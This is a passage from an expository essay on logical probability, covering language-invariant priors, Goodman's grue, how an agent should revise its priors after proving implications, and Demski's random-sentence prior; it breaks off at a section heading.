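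Kließ and Paris show that a prior under which different objects are independent extends to a language-invariant family with the same independence if and only if the probability of each kind is the average of x^j (1 − x)^(q − j), where j is the number of the q predicates that the kind negates and x has the same distribution for every kind. This is de Finetti's theorem applied to predicates instead of objects, with the predicates treated as tosses of one coin of unknown bias. The probability that exactly one of two predicates holds of an object is then the average of 2x(1 − x), which is at most 1/2. Language invariance therefore rules out any prior expectation that two predicates will usually exclude each other.

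Kließ and Paris drop the assumption that objects are independent and prove that the language-invariant priors are exactly the averages of priors of one type. Each prior of this type comes from an infinitely large table of yes and no entries, with predicates as rows and objects as columns, by drawing a random row for each predicate in the language and a random column for each object. Adding a predicate means drawing another row, which leaves the rows already drawn unchanged. Priors that come from a single table are also the only language-invariant ones under which two sentences are independent whenever they share neither objects nor predicates.

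They also show that every prior with predicate exchangeability equals (1 + c) times one language-invariant prior minus c times another, for some c ≥ 0. The subtraction is needed exactly when the prior cannot be extended. For a single object, the prior under which "red" and "round" always disagree is twice the fair prior, which gives each of the four kinds probability 1/4, minus the prior that gives probability 1/2 each to both and neither. The result is 2/4 − 1/2 = 0 for both and for neither, and 2/4 − 0 = 1/2 for red only and for round only.

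### Redefined predicates, and "grue"

If a prior is language invariant, adding or permuting predicates doesn't change an agent's probabilities, but redefining predicates can. For example, the prior that makes every predicate true of every object independently with probability 0.8 is language invariant. It gives "red if and only if round" probability 0.68 for any object when "red" and "round" are the predicates, but 0.8 when "red if and only if round" replaces "round" as a predicate. The same kind of replacement changed the probabilities in the example of the two conjectures with probability 0.8.

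The λ priors are more robust because they give every kind the same starting weight, so they stay the same under any one-to-one relabelling of the kinds, including that one. But like the fair prior, they change when a new predicate merges kinds unevenly.

They also fail when a definition treats different objects differently. In the best-known example, from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, an emerald is *grue* if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Suppose every emerald is green or blue, and three emeralds examined before the date are green, and therefore also grue. The next emerald is first examined after the date. An agent with "green" as its only predicate and λ = 2 gives probability 4/5 to that emerald being green. An agent with the same evidence and formula, but with "grue" as its only predicate, gives probability 4/5 to its being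 grue, which means blue.

Exchangeability gives no reason to prefer either prior, because each is exchangeable only in its own vocabulary. The more complicated definition of "grue" is not a reason either, because someone who grew up with "grue" and its opposite would have to mention the date to define "green".

One could add the date to the language as a predicate, "examined early". Replacing "green" with "grue" is then a one-to-one relabelling of the four kinds, so the λ priors treat both words equally. But this is because the agent doesn't generalise at all from emeralds examined early to those examined late. It has seen none examined late, so it gives the first of these probability 1/2 of being green, as it did with the non-round object.

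Carnap accepted this dependence on language in his own system. *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (2017) notes that the system gives each problem domain a separate language with its own predicates, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* describes his logical concept of probability as entirely relative to a linguistic framework. On this view both agents are right within their frameworks, but that doesn't settle whose probabilities to use when betting on the next emerald.

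De Finetti's answer is better. Huttegger reports that de Finetti regarded exchangeability as a personal judgement about how a set of observations are related, based on knowledge rather than ignorance. A jeweller who believes that an emerald's colour depends on its chemistry, and not on when anyone looks at it, has a reason to treat emeralds as exchangeable with respect to "green". The drawback is that her prior no longer comes from the form of her language.

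### Indifference as a permutation of symbols

Swanson (2024), in *The Principles of Probability*, makes precise the idea that names should not matter. A valid proof stays valid if one permutes its symbols consistently throughout, predicates with predicates and names with names. Swanson extends this to probability by requiring that a sentence and its permuted version have the same probability if the permutation turns the evidence into logically equivalent evidence. Exchangeability is a special case of this rule.

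The rule is weaker than the older principle of indifference. The rule gives a tossed coin probability 1/2 of landing heads, because swapping "heads" and "tails" leaves the agent's information unchanged. But it permits any probability for "the book is red" when "red" is the only predicate, because there is no other predicate to swap it with. An agent cannot use the rule to derive a probability of 1/2 for "colorful" as a single atom.

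The rule also does not settle Carnap's choice of measure. For two balls, each black or white, Swanson shows that it requires only that "both black" be as probable as "both white", and that the two mixed cases be equally probable. The fair prior, which gives each case 1/4, meets both conditions. So does equal weight for structures, which gives 1/3 to each uniform case and 1/6 to each mixed one. Symmetry between symbols therefore does not determine how fast an agent should learn, or whether it should learn at all.

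Adding a definition can still change the probabilities. Suppose c is either 0 or 1, and the agent knows that 0 is less than 1. The rule permits any probability for c = 0, because 0 and 1 play different roles. Now define d as 1 − c. Exchanging c and d leaves the information unchanged, so c = 0 and d = 0 must be equally probable. Since d = 0 means c = 1, the probability of c = 0 must be 1/2.

Swanson also describes a case with three possible values in which one definition makes two values equally probable and a further definition removes that conclusion. His explanation is that a new definition changes the meaning of the original symbol, because nothing in the enlarged language marks which symbol came first. That may be right as formal syntax, but an agent that introduces d as an abbreviation knows which symbol came first and has no reason to revise its opinion of c.

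### Numbers as instances

This method suits numbers poorly. Swanson points out that they are not interchangeable, since 0 is the additive identity and 1 is not, so exchanging their names turns truths into falsehoods. If an agent knows only that a number lies between 0 and 1, Swanson's rule permits every distribution over that interval. Claims about particular digits of pi are not interchangeable either, because arithmetic distinguishes the 87,653rd position from every other. An agent that treats mathematical instances as exchangeable is making a judgement in de Finetti's sense, without a symmetry to support it.

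Judging instances to be exchangeable sometimes helps. If the agent treats the ten classes of even numbers as exchangeable and sets λ to 2, Goldbach's conjecture has probability 1/11, compared with 1/1,024 under independence. Given that nine classes conform, the tenth does too with probability 10/11. The conjecture's probability still depends on how the agent divides the numbers, but much less sharply than under independence. A hundred classes would give 1/101.

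Taking each even number as a separate instance is worse. After n successes, the next N cases all succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + N + 1), which falls to 0 as N grows, so the whole conjecture has probability 0 however many cases have been checked. In de Finetti's terms, the agent has given no weight to a bias of exactly 1. If it puts half of its weight there and spreads the rest evenly, the conjecture has probability (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n successes. To do this, the agent has to single out a property for special treatment, so the choice of predicates matters again.

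Exchangeability is the wrong judgement for primes, because primes become rarer as numbers grow. With λ = 2, an agent that has checked the first 100 numbers and found 25 primes gives any other number a probability of 26/102, or about 1/4, of being prime. This is far too high for a number near 10^100.

De Finetti's *partial exchangeability* relaxes the assumption by treating instances as exchangeable only within types, such as men and women in a medical trial. The agent could sort numbers by size and last digit and learn the frequency of primes in each group. But infinitely many other properties of a number bear on whether it is prime, and the agent has to choose which to sort by before it can learn any frequencies.

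## Logically related atoms: imposing the relations the agent has found

An agent with a fair product prior over two atoms A and B gives each of the four truth assignments probability 1/4. Suppose it then proves that A implies B. The case where A is true and B is false is now impossible, and the agent has to move that quarter of the weight somewhere else. The proof does not determine where, and there are at least three natural answers:

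- *Conditioning.* The agent drops the impossible case and scales up the other three equally, so each gets 1/3.
- *Keeping P(A).* The agent leaves A at 1/2 and makes B certain given A. All the freed weight goes to the case where both are true.
- *Rewriting A.* The agent replaces A with "B and C", where C is a new fair atom for whatever A claims beyond B. All the freed weight goes to the case where both A and B are false.

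| | Before the proof | Conditioning | Keeping P(A) | Rewriting A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| A and not B | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B and not A | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Neither | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| P(A) | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| P(B) | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 1/2 |

Keeping P(A) also amounts to a rewriting, since replacing B with "A or D", where D is a new fair atom, gives the same numbers. Both of these repairs therefore give the agent a fair product prior again, over different atoms. Conditioning keeps the old atoms, but they are no longer independent. No set of fair independent atoms could produce the thirds that result from conditioning, because such atoms only yield fractions whose denominator is a power of 2.

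Each repair makes an assumption about what the proof showed. Conditioning assumes that the proof excluded one case and didn't change how the other three compare. Maximum entropy gives the same result, as it did for "flying-bird" and "bird". Keeping P(A) assumes that discovering that B follows from A doesn't affect the agent's grounds for A, while rewriting A assumes that it doesn't affect the agent's grounds for B.

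The agent described earlier gave 0.9 to Goldbach's conjecture (A) and 0.5 to the claim that 10 is the sum of two primes (B). When it notices that A implies B, conditioning on the implication changes P(A) to 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82, and P(B) to about 0.91. Keeping P(A) at 0.9 instead raises P(B) to 0.95. Rewriting A as "B and C", with C at 0.9, lowers P(A) to 0.45 and leaves P(B) at 0.5. If the 0.9 came from long study of the conjecture and the 0.5 was a default for a sentence the agent had never looked at, keeping P(A) is clearly best. If B were a famous open problem and A an unfamiliar claim that turned out to settle it, rewriting A would be more sensible. The right repair therefore depends on where the original probabilities came from, and a product prior doesn't contain that information.

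### A claim with many consequences

A drawback of conditioning is that an atom's probability falls as the agent proves that it implies more of the other atoms. Suppose A implies n other atoms, B1 to Bn. If A is true, they must all be true, which leaves one assignment, but if A is false, they can take any values, which leaves 2^n. The remaining assignments all have equal weight, so P(A) = 1/(1 + 2^n).

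| Consequences found | Conditioning | Keeping P(A) | Rewriting A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| 5 | 1/33 | 1/2 | 1/64 |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | 1/2 | 1/2,048 |

After ten such proofs, the agent gives A a probability of about 0.001, though it has refuted none of the ten consequences and found no other evidence against A.

Sometimes this is exactly right. Let A abbreviate "these ten remote digits of pi are all odd", and suppose the agent gave A probability 1/2 before unpacking the abbreviation. It then finds that A implies each of ten claims about single digits, and its probability for A falls to 1/1,025. When it also notices that the ten claims together imply A, the probability becomes 1/1,024, which is what the agent would have given A at the start if it had unpacked the abbreviation first. More generally, an agent that regards ten claims as independent and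 gives each probability 1/2 can give at most 1/1,024 to anything that implies them all.

By contrast, mathematicians have derived many results from the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about the distribution of the primes, without becoming more doubtful of it with each one. As with the ten classes of even numbers in the Goldbach example, they expect many of these results to hold for a common reason, which may be the hypothesis itself. The fall to 0.001 is an artefact whenever the agent assumed only by default that the consequences were independent. That will be common, since independence is hard to defend even outside mathematics. Hosni and Landes (2023), in *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability*, remark that arguing for independence gets very tricky outside the clear cases in which no reasonable physical interaction can be expected.

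The size of the fall also depends on things that have no bearing on A:

- *How the agent divides the consequences.* If one atom K covers all ten, the agent finds one implication and P(A) is 1/3. With ten atoms it is 1/1,025.
- *What else it has noticed about them.* If B1 implies B2, B2 implies B3 and so on, only 12 assignments survive for A and the ten consequences, and P(A) is 1/12.
- *The order of discovery.* With k consequences still unproved, P(A) is 1/(1 + 2^k), so it climbs back to 1/2 once the agent has proved all ten. An agent that proved the ten first and found the implications later would have stayed at 1/2 throughout.
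- *The direction of the search.* If m other atoms imply A and A implies n, then P(A) = 1/(1 + 2^(n − m)), which is 1/2 again when the two numbers match.

The last point is the most troubling, because every sentence has infinitely many consequences and is implied by infinitely many others. The agent's confidence in A therefore depends partly on which of these it looked for, and someone who chooses which proofs the agent sees can steer that confidence.

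Learning only half of a definition can change the agent's probabilities. Let D abbreviate "A or X", and suppose the agent starts by treating all three as fair atoms. If it notices only that A implies D, it lowers the probability of A from 1/2 to 1/3. When it learns the rest of the definition, the probability of A returns to 1/2, because each combination of truth values for A and X now allows exactly one value of D.

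### Coherence over what the agent has not ruled out

None of this establishes which repairs a rational agent may use. A bounded agent cannot meet the usual standard, coherence with all logical consequences, so answering the question requires a norm that it can meet. Hacking suggested one in 1967, and Pettigrew's *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (2020) develops it furthest.

Under the betting argument for coherence, an agent is irrational if her bets lose money in every possible world, so the result depends on which worlds count as possible. The standard version counts the logically possible worlds. Hacking instead counted the *personally possible* worlds, those the person has not yet ruled out by observation, reasoning or anything else. On his version, betting against a bookmaker who has computed the digit of pi does not make a person irrational, because she wins in some worlds she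 has not ruled out.

By a theorem of de Finetti's, an agent avoids sure loss over a set of worlds exactly when its probabilities are a weighted average of the truth assignments for those worlds. Pettigrew works through an example with three sentences, A, B and C, where C is in fact "A or B":

1. The agent has not looked at how the sentences are built. All eight truth assignments are open, and any three probabilities are allowed, even ones that make C less likely than A.
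2. It realises that C is "A or B". Four assignments remain, and P(C) must now be at least as high as P(A) and as P(B), and no higher than their sum.
3. It learns that A and B cannot both be true. Three assignments remain, and P(C) must equal P(A) + P(B).

The norm is therefore weaker than propositional consistency, since at the first stage even "A or B" behaves like an atom. It becomes stricter as the agent learns. If the agent has proved only that A implies B, the norm requires only that P(A) ≤ P(B). All three repairs satisfy this, as would P(A) = 0.1 and P(B) = 0.9.

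Pettigrew also has a more selective norm for changing probabilities. Suppose the agent has opinions about A and B, 1/2 each, but none about "A and B". Some weighting of the open cases must then fit its present opinions, and its new opinions must come from conditioning that weighting. He calls this *superconditioning*. If "A and B" has weight x, then "A and not B" and "B and not A" must each have weight 1/2 − x, and "neither" must have weight x. Excluding "A and not B" leaves P(A) = x/(x + 1/2) and P(B) = (1/2)/(x + 1/2), which add up to 1 whatever x is. Conditioning the product prior satisfies the norm, since it gives 1/3 and 2/3. Keeping P(A) gives a sum of 5/4 and rewriting A gives 3/4, so both violate it.

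A bookmaker can exploit the misfit. Suppose the agent is about to learn whether "A and not B" is true, and plans to keep P(A) at 1/2 and raise P(B) to 3/4 if that turns out to be false. The bookmaker first buys two tickets on A and one on B from the agent at 50 cents each, for a total of $1.50. Each ticket pays a dollar if its sentence is true. If A is true and B is false, the tickets pay $2. Otherwise he sells them back at the new prices for $1.75, so he profits either way. Against an agent that plans to rewrite A, he starts by selling one ticket on A and two on B.

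This is a good argument for conditioning when the agent plans ahead and the discovery only rules out a case, but proofs usually do more than that. A proof that A implies B may reveal that B is "A or D", which gives the agent reason to think its original atoms were badly chosen. The agent had no plan for this discovery, so the bookmaker has no plan to exploit. The example of the ten consequences also showed that consistency with the starting weights does not make those weights sensible.

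Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, objects that norms of this kind may not rule out any assignment of probabilities. He is criticising a version by the philosopher Robbie Williams, in which the relevant worlds are those that might, as far as the person is concerned, be actual. Suppose someone gives rain tomorrow 1/2, snow 1/2, and "rain or snow" 3/4. One can always say that she must think it might do both, and then she has broken no rule. Pettigrew replies that ruling out worlds and setting probabilities are separate processes, so a person's probabilities can fail to match the worlds they have ruled out. A logic teacher who has checked a formula many times has ruled out every world where it is false. If some lapse leaves him only 50 per cent confident in it, he violates the norm.

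Dogramaci himself prefers to state the requirement in terms of knowledge, as Hacking did. In his amended version, if a person has considered A and B, and *can know* that "A and not B" is false, she should give B at least as much probability as A. The condition is "can know" so that she cannot escape the requirement by refusing to draw an obvious conclusion. It does not cover a remote theorem for which she has no proof. For an agent that keeps a list of the relations it has proved, the two views differ little in practice, since the list shows which cases are ruled out.

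Pettigrew uses I. J. Good's theorem on the value of information to argue that even a norm this forgiving gives agents a reason to do logic. Suppose a bet wins a dollar if a remote digit of pi is odd and loses a dollar if it is even. The bet is worth nothing to an agent that assigns probability 1/2 to each outcome. If the agent computes the digit first, it will take the bet only when it would win, which is worth 50 cents on average. It should therefore do the computation if that costs less than 50 cents, and can be criticised if it does not. Simple logical truths take almost no effort to check, so ignorance of them is rarely excusable, and an agent for whom reasoning took no time or effort would have to be logically omniscient.

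This seems right as a standard for judging an agent from outside. It is less useful as advice, because estimating the value of a proof is itself reasoning that takes time and effort, and an agent with no probabilities for individual worlds may get different answers from different weightings. In that case Pettigrew requires the reasoning only if every weighting favours it.

### Entailment as an atom

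So far the agent has learned that A implies B by excluding the case where A is true and B is false. This has no effect if the agent already gives that case probability 0. For example, astronomers had known for decades that the point of Mercury's orbit nearest the Sun advances slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed. Einstein then found that his gravitational field equations entailed this advance, and the discovery seemed to support the equations strongly. But if H is the equations and E the advance, a physicist who was already certain of E gave "H and not E" probability 0, so excluding that case leaves the probability of H unchanged. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence.

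Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) proposes treating "H entails E" as an atom with its own probability. One condition ties this atom to H and E: the prior assigns zero probability to cases where H and "H entails E" are true but E is false. This enforces *modus ponens*, the inference from H and "H entails E" to E. Garber proved that some priors respect the connectives and satisfy this condition while leaving the agent unsure about entailments.

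Such a prior is easy to build for A, B and "A entails B". The condition excludes one of the eight truth assignments, and the other seven can each have weight 1/7. "A entails B" is true in three of them, so its probability is 3/7. If the agent then proves the entailment, P(A) becomes 1/3 and P(B) becomes 2/3, the same values that conditioning gave before.

Under this prior, however, P(A) is 3/7 before the agent has proved anything, because the excluded assignment was one in which A was true. With n further atoms and a possible entailment from A to each, P(A) is 3^n/(3^n + 4^n), which is about 0.05 for n = 10. An agent can therefore lose most of its confidence in A merely by adding sentences for entailments that might hold. It can prevent this by choosing unequal weights that keep P(A) at 1/2, but then the prior no longer follows from treating the cases equally.

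The problem of old evidence also requires unequal weights. When E is certain, four cases remain, depending on whether H is true and whether H entails E.

| | Equal weights | Unequal weights |
|---|---|---|
| H, and H entails E | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| H, and H does not entail E | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Not H, and H entails E | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Not H, and H does not entail E | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| P(H) before the proof | 0.5 | 0.5 |
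| P(H) after the proof | 0.5 | about 0.67 |

So the proof can raise the physicist's confidence in H, but nothing in the modus ponens condition makes it do so.

The main objection is that the condition is too weak to make the new atom mean entailment. Any sentence that guarantees B when combined with A will satisfy it, including B itself. One could add further laws, such as that if A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C. But a complete set of laws, applied to every sentence, would bring back logical omniscience. A defender of Garber can reply that a bounded agent needs only the laws it has found so far, and that a prior never fixes what its atoms mean. For example, a prior over "red" and "round" doesn't make those words refer to colour and shape. The reply is fair, but a defender who gives it concedes that the main difficulty is choosing the weights.

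Pettigrew adds that an agent cannot do all logical learning by learning that atoms are true. Someone who does not yet understand "entails" has to exclude exactly the case that modus ponens forbids, in which H and "H entails E" are true but E is false. If she has opinions only about H, E and "H entails E", learning that one of them is true never excludes just that case. She could add their conjunction to her list, but she would first have to learn what the conjunction means, which raises the same difficulty. Agents therefore need a way to exclude cases directly.

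Other critics reject the approach as an account of scientific evidence. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style*, argues that it has serious internal difficulties, that no version of it can solve the problem of old evidence, and that it is unnecessary because ordinary Bayesian methods suffice. Later versions by Hartmann and Fitelson and by Sprenger allow H to explain E without entailing it, but *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* finds them either unsound or under-motivated. These criticisms concern whether proofs can confirm theories as physicists thought, so an agent could still use entailment atoms to keep track of which relations it suspects.

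### What exact conditioning costs

With a fair prior, conditioning means counting the truth assignments that remain and those among them in which A is true. The formula 1/(1 + 2^n) was easy to find only because the implications formed a simple pattern.

For arbitrary relations, no known method is always much faster than checking every assignment. Counting the assignments that satisfy the relations would also show whether any exist, which is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of a problem with no known fast solution. Counting can be hard even when satisfiability is trivial. If every relation has the form "this atom implies that one", making all atoms true satisfies every relation, yet counting the satisfying assignments is in general as hard as for arbitrary formulas. An agent that has proved a few hundred implications may therefore know exactly which relations to impose but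 be unable to compute the resulting probabilities.

The difficulty remains even if the agent gives up the fair prior and asks only whether any prior fits its probabilities for some compounds, or a list of inequalities between those probabilities. Baldi and Hosni (2022) point out in *A Logic-Based Tractable Approximation of Probability* that this problem is NP-complete, so a fast general method for it would also solve satisfiability quickly.

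The problem is worse for the whole of arithmetic. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) examines priors that give every arithmetical truth probability 1. No formula of arithmetic can define such a prior, because it would also define the set of true sentences, as those with probability 1, and Tarski proved that no formula can do that. The most natural weakening requires agreement only with what is provable. A formula can define some priors of this kind, but still no program can compute them.

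A bounded agent therefore has to limit which relations it imposes as well as which it looks for.

### A limited list of sentences

The simplest limit is a finite list. *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Logical Probabilities*, an online essay, outlines a method that Paul Christiano proposed in a 2014 report:

1. Choose a finite set of sentences, together with their negations.
2. Impose consistency conditions that a computer can check quickly for any pair of them. For example, a sentence and its double negation must have the same probability.
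3. Give each sentence a starting weight that is larger for shorter sentences.
4. Among the probabilities that meet the conditions, choose those closest to the starting weights, as measured by cross-entropy, a quantity related to the relative entropy used earlier.

The probabilities of a sentence and its negation must add up to 1, so long sentences are not automatically improbable. If the agent knows nothing else about a long sentence, the sentence still gets probability 1/2. Length matters when there are three or more competing options of different lengths. The essay's author doubts this part and asks what information would justify treating longer sentences as less likely. He also describes his own method, which drops the starting weights and maximises entropy subject to the relations the agent has proved. Both methods check much the same relations.

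Both methods also depend on which sentences are on the agent's list. Suppose A implies B in one obvious step, B implies C in another, and the agent checks only one-step implications. If its list contains A and C but not B, it finds no relation between them. Maximum entropy then gives both probability 1/2, and probabilities of 0.9 for A and 0.5 for C would also pass the check, even though A implies C. If the agent adds B to the list, four of the eight truth assignments remain, and maximum entropy gives A, B and C probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4.

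Mathematicians would call B a lemma. Adding it has halved the probability of A and raised that of C by half. Some change was appropriate, since A does imply C, but its size depends on how many intermediate steps someone wrote out in proving the same theorem. An agent that saw directly that A implies C would give A a probability of 1/3 and C a probability of 2/3. If the list has ten intermediate steps between A and C, the probabilities are 1/13 and 12/13.

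### Splitting cases to a limited depth

Baldi and Hosni limit the reasoning instead. They start from a puzzle in which Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes. If Anne is married, she is looking at George, who is not, and if she is unmarried, Jack is looking at her. Over 80 per cent of people get this wrong, and most of those answer that it cannot be determined. Finding the right answer requires splitting the problem into two cases without knowing which is actual.

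In the logic that Baldi and Hosni use, an agent at depth 0 can apply simple rules, such as deriving A from "A and B", but cannot reason by cases. At depth k it can make up to k nested case splits. The agent can make every classical inference at some depth, and at any fixed depth a computer can check inferences in time that grows polynomially with the length of the sentences.

The agent's probabilities are based on the *support*, the set of sentences to which it can assign weights from the information it has. Each split divides the weight of a case between its two branches. The agent's *belief* in a sentence is the total weight of the branches where simple rules derive it, and the sentence's *plausibility* is the total weight of the branches where they do not derive its negation.

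For example, an urn contains red, yellow and green balls, and the agent knows that a third are red. The support consists of "red", with weight 1/3, and "yellow or green", with weight 2/3. At depth 0, belief in yellow is 0 and its plausibility is 2/3. The gap reflects the agent's lack of information about how the 2/3 divides between yellow and green. At depth 1, the agent can split "yellow or green" on whether the ball is yellow. If it then divides the weight evenly, belief in yellow and its plausibility are both 1/3. Baldi and Hosni stress that the agent chooses the even division and was not told it.

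The same method applies to an agent that knows only that A implies B. The agent's support is the single sentence "not A, or B", with weight 1, and at depth 0 it has belief 0 in A and in B. Suppose the agent divides the weight evenly at every split.

| First split | After one split: belief in A, B | Second split | After two splits: belief in A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| On A | 1/2, 1/2 | On B, where A is false | 1/2, 3/4 |
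| On B | 0, 1/2 | On A, where B is true | 1/4, 1/2 |

Splitting on A first gives the same numbers as keeping P(A), and splitting on B first gives the same numbers as rewriting A. To match conditioning, the agent would have to split on A first and give 1/3 to A and 2/3 to "not A". The agent therefore still has to choose between the three repairs, now by choosing which sentence to split on first and how to weight the two cases.

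A poor choice of split can leave the agent in doubt about a tautology. "(p or not p) or q" is true in every truth assignment. An agent with no information that splits on p can derive it in both branches, so its belief is 1. If it splits on q instead, it can derive the sentence by simple rules only in the branch where q is true. If it weights the two branches equally, its belief is 1/2. Baldi and Hosni deal with this by requiring the agent to pick splits that decide the sentence of interest in as many branches as possible. This assumes that the agent can find such splits.

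They prove that at a fixed depth an agent can check in polynomial time whether suitable beliefs and plausibilities fit a list of inequalities. The agent must use the same splits under every sentence in the support, and it may split only on sentences that occur as parts of those sentences. The bound still grows very quickly with depth. With s such parts, there are at most s^(2^k − 1) ways to choose the splits at depth k. For s = 20, this is 8,000 at depth 2 and 1.28 billion at depth 3. To reproduce an arbitrary probability function over n atoms, their construction goes to depth n and has 2^n branches, which is equivalent to the full truth table.

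The restriction to parts of the support keeps the search manageable, but it excludes lemmas. In mathematics, it often helps to split into cases based on something the problem never mentions, such as whether an auxiliary number is prime. An agent can consider those cases only if someone has put a sentence about that number into the support. All the methods above start from a list of sentences, and the agent's probabilities depend on which sentences are listed. The philosopher Schwarz would like a model of limited access to information that doesn't assume the agent stores it in sentences, or in any other particular form, but he is unsure whether such a model is possible.

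## Priors made by drawing sentences at random

An agent that cannot decide which sentences belong on its list could put all of them on it. Demski, in *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), does so by building a theory at random:

1. Draw a sentence, with short sentences likelier than long ones.
2. Keep the sentence if it is consistent with those kept so far. Otherwise discard it.
3. Repeat without end.

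The probability of A is the chance that A ends up in the theory.

This prior is coherent. Each sentence has the same positive chance at every draw, so it is eventually drawn. If the theory already contradicts A by then, the theory implies "not A", so "not A" is added when it is drawn. The finished theory therefore contains exactly one of A and "not A", for every A, along with everything its sentences imply. The laws of probability follow from this. For example, P(A) ≤ P(B) whenever A implies B, because every finished theory that contains A also contains B.

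This construction treats no sentence as an atom, since the consistency test considers everything inside a sentence, including its quantifiers. But the prior depends on how sentences are drawn, much as other priors depend on the choice of atoms. Demski's grammar picks each symbol of a sentence at random and refers to predicates by number. At each step in writing the number, each of the ten digits has a 1/11 chance, as does ending the number. When the grammar calls for a predicate, it therefore picks number 7 with a chance of 1/121 and number 7,000 with a chance of 1/161,051. An agent that swapped the numbers of two such predicates would have a different prior.

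### One more sentence on the list

Suppose the agent draws only from A, B and their negations, each with equal probability. Whichever of A and "not A" is drawn first determines whether A is true, and the same goes for B. Each is equally likely to be true or false, so P(A) = 1/2. The two results are independent, so P(A and B) = 1/4. These are the same values as under the fair product prior.

Now add "A and B" and its negation, "not both", so that each of the six sentences has a chance of 1/6.

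| First sentence drawn | Chance that A gets in | Chance that "A and B" gets in |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/2 |
| not A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| not B | 1/2 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| not both | 3/8 | 0 |
| Average | 9/16 | 1/3 |

If B comes first, then A is equivalent to "A and B", and "not A" is equivalent to "not both". Two draws make A true and two make it false, so A has probability 1/2. If "not both" comes first, four draws still matter. Drawing A makes A true, drawing "not A" or B makes it false, and drawing "not B" leaves it open, in which case A has probability 1/2. The probability of A is therefore the average of 1, 0, 0 and 1/2, which is 3/8.

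Adding "A and B" to the list raises P(A) from 1/2 to 9/16 and P(A and B) from 1/4 to 1/3, although the agent has learned nothing and could already express "A and B" with the old list. P(A) rises because drawing "A and B" makes A true, while drawing "not both" only makes A less likely.

The effect is smaller if the agent prefers short sentences. If it draws each of the two compounds w times as often as each of the other four sentences, then P(A and B) = (1 + w)/(4 + 2w). This is 1/4 when w is 0, about 0.26 when w is 1/10, and close to 1/2 when w is very large. The method also makes the earlier examples less extreme. "There is life on Mars" had probability 1/2 as an atom and 3/4 as "plant life or animal life". If the list consists of the sentences for plant life and animal life, their disjunction, and the negations of all three, the disjunction has probability 2/3.

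In an online discussion of Demski's prior, one participant suggested the simpler method of taking a finite set of sentences and picking at random among the truth assignments that fit what the agent knows. Another replied that the result would depend heavily on the set and would not converge as the set grew. Demski's prior covers all sentences at once, but the participants also argued over an example in which its preference for short sentences causes problems.

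Let q be the claim that exactly one of a, b and c is true. With equal weights, learning q gives each of the three a probability of 1/3. But suppose a and q are short and b and c are long, so that the agent nearly always settles a first, q second and b third. Half of the theories that contain q also contain a, because the agent settled a before q could affect it. The other half divide equally between b and c, so the probabilities of a, b and c given q are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

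The critics worried about the same effect on a larger scale. An agent might find that 90 per cent of a long run of claims are true, with no pattern to the exceptions. It should then give each further claim a probability of about 0.9, but the prior may leave the shorter claims closer to 1/2. A defender replied that the agent would give far more weight to simple theories, such as one on which the claims fail exactly for multiples of 10, than to theories that settle the cases one by one, but conceded that the simplest claims might still end up too close to 1/2. This is a defect because the length of a claim about a patternless sequence is no evidence for or against it.

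### From instances to a universal claim

A theory can contain "n has F" for every number n and still not contain "every n has F". For example, suppose the axioms of arithmetic are consistent, and let F be the property of not encoding a proof of a contradiction from them. An agent can check each number by calculation, so every instance is a theorem and has probability 1. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the axioms do not prove the universal claim. An agent that starts from the axioms may therefore draw the negation of the universal claim and keep it, so the universal claim has probability below 1.

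The *Gaifman condition*, which Haim Gaifman introduced in 1964, excludes such priors. It requires the probability of "every n has F" to equal the limit, as N grows, of the probability that the first N numbers all have F. Equivalently, the probability of "some n has F" must equal the limit of the probability that at least one of the first N numbers has F.

The Gaifman condition affects whether an agent can learn a universal claim from its instances. Let c be the prior probability of the claim, and let d be the limit, as N grows, of the prior probability that its first N instances are all true. After the agent sees that the first N instances are true, its probability for the claim is c divided by the prior probability of those instances, which tends to c/d. If c is positive and the Gaifman condition holds, then c = d and the agent becomes certain of the claim in the limit. If c is less than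 d, the agent's confidence never exceeds c/d, which is less than 1. Demski acknowledges that his prior has this limitation. He thinks it fits the semantics of first-order logic, in which quantifiers range over objects but not over properties, though he finds it undesirable in other cases.

The Gaifman condition is not enough for learning, because c and d can both be 0. The exchangeable prior that treated each even number as a separate instance of Goldbach's conjecture had this problem. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Ng and colleagues, 2012) therefore combines the condition with a principle from the nineteenth-century economist Antoine Augustin Cournot. Cournot held that an event singled out in advance does not happen if its probability is zero, so an agent must give positive probability to anything possible.

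The two requirements conflict if "possible" means "true in some model". "The axioms of arithmetic are inconsistent" is true in some models of arithmetic, but it must have probability 0 under the Gaifman condition. Hutter and colleagues therefore weaken Cournot's principle by limiting it to *separating* models. In a separating model, any two different functions definable in the language must differ for some argument that has a name.

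One can build a prior that meets both requirements by listing the sentences that are true in some separating model, choosing such a model for each, and giving the models weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the models in which it is true. Each sentence on the list gets a positive probability from its own model, and universal claims behave as required because, in every model, a universal claim is true exactly when all its named instances are true. The order of the list strongly affects the probabilities, much as the drawing distribution does in Demski's prior.

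### The Gaifman condition over arithmetic

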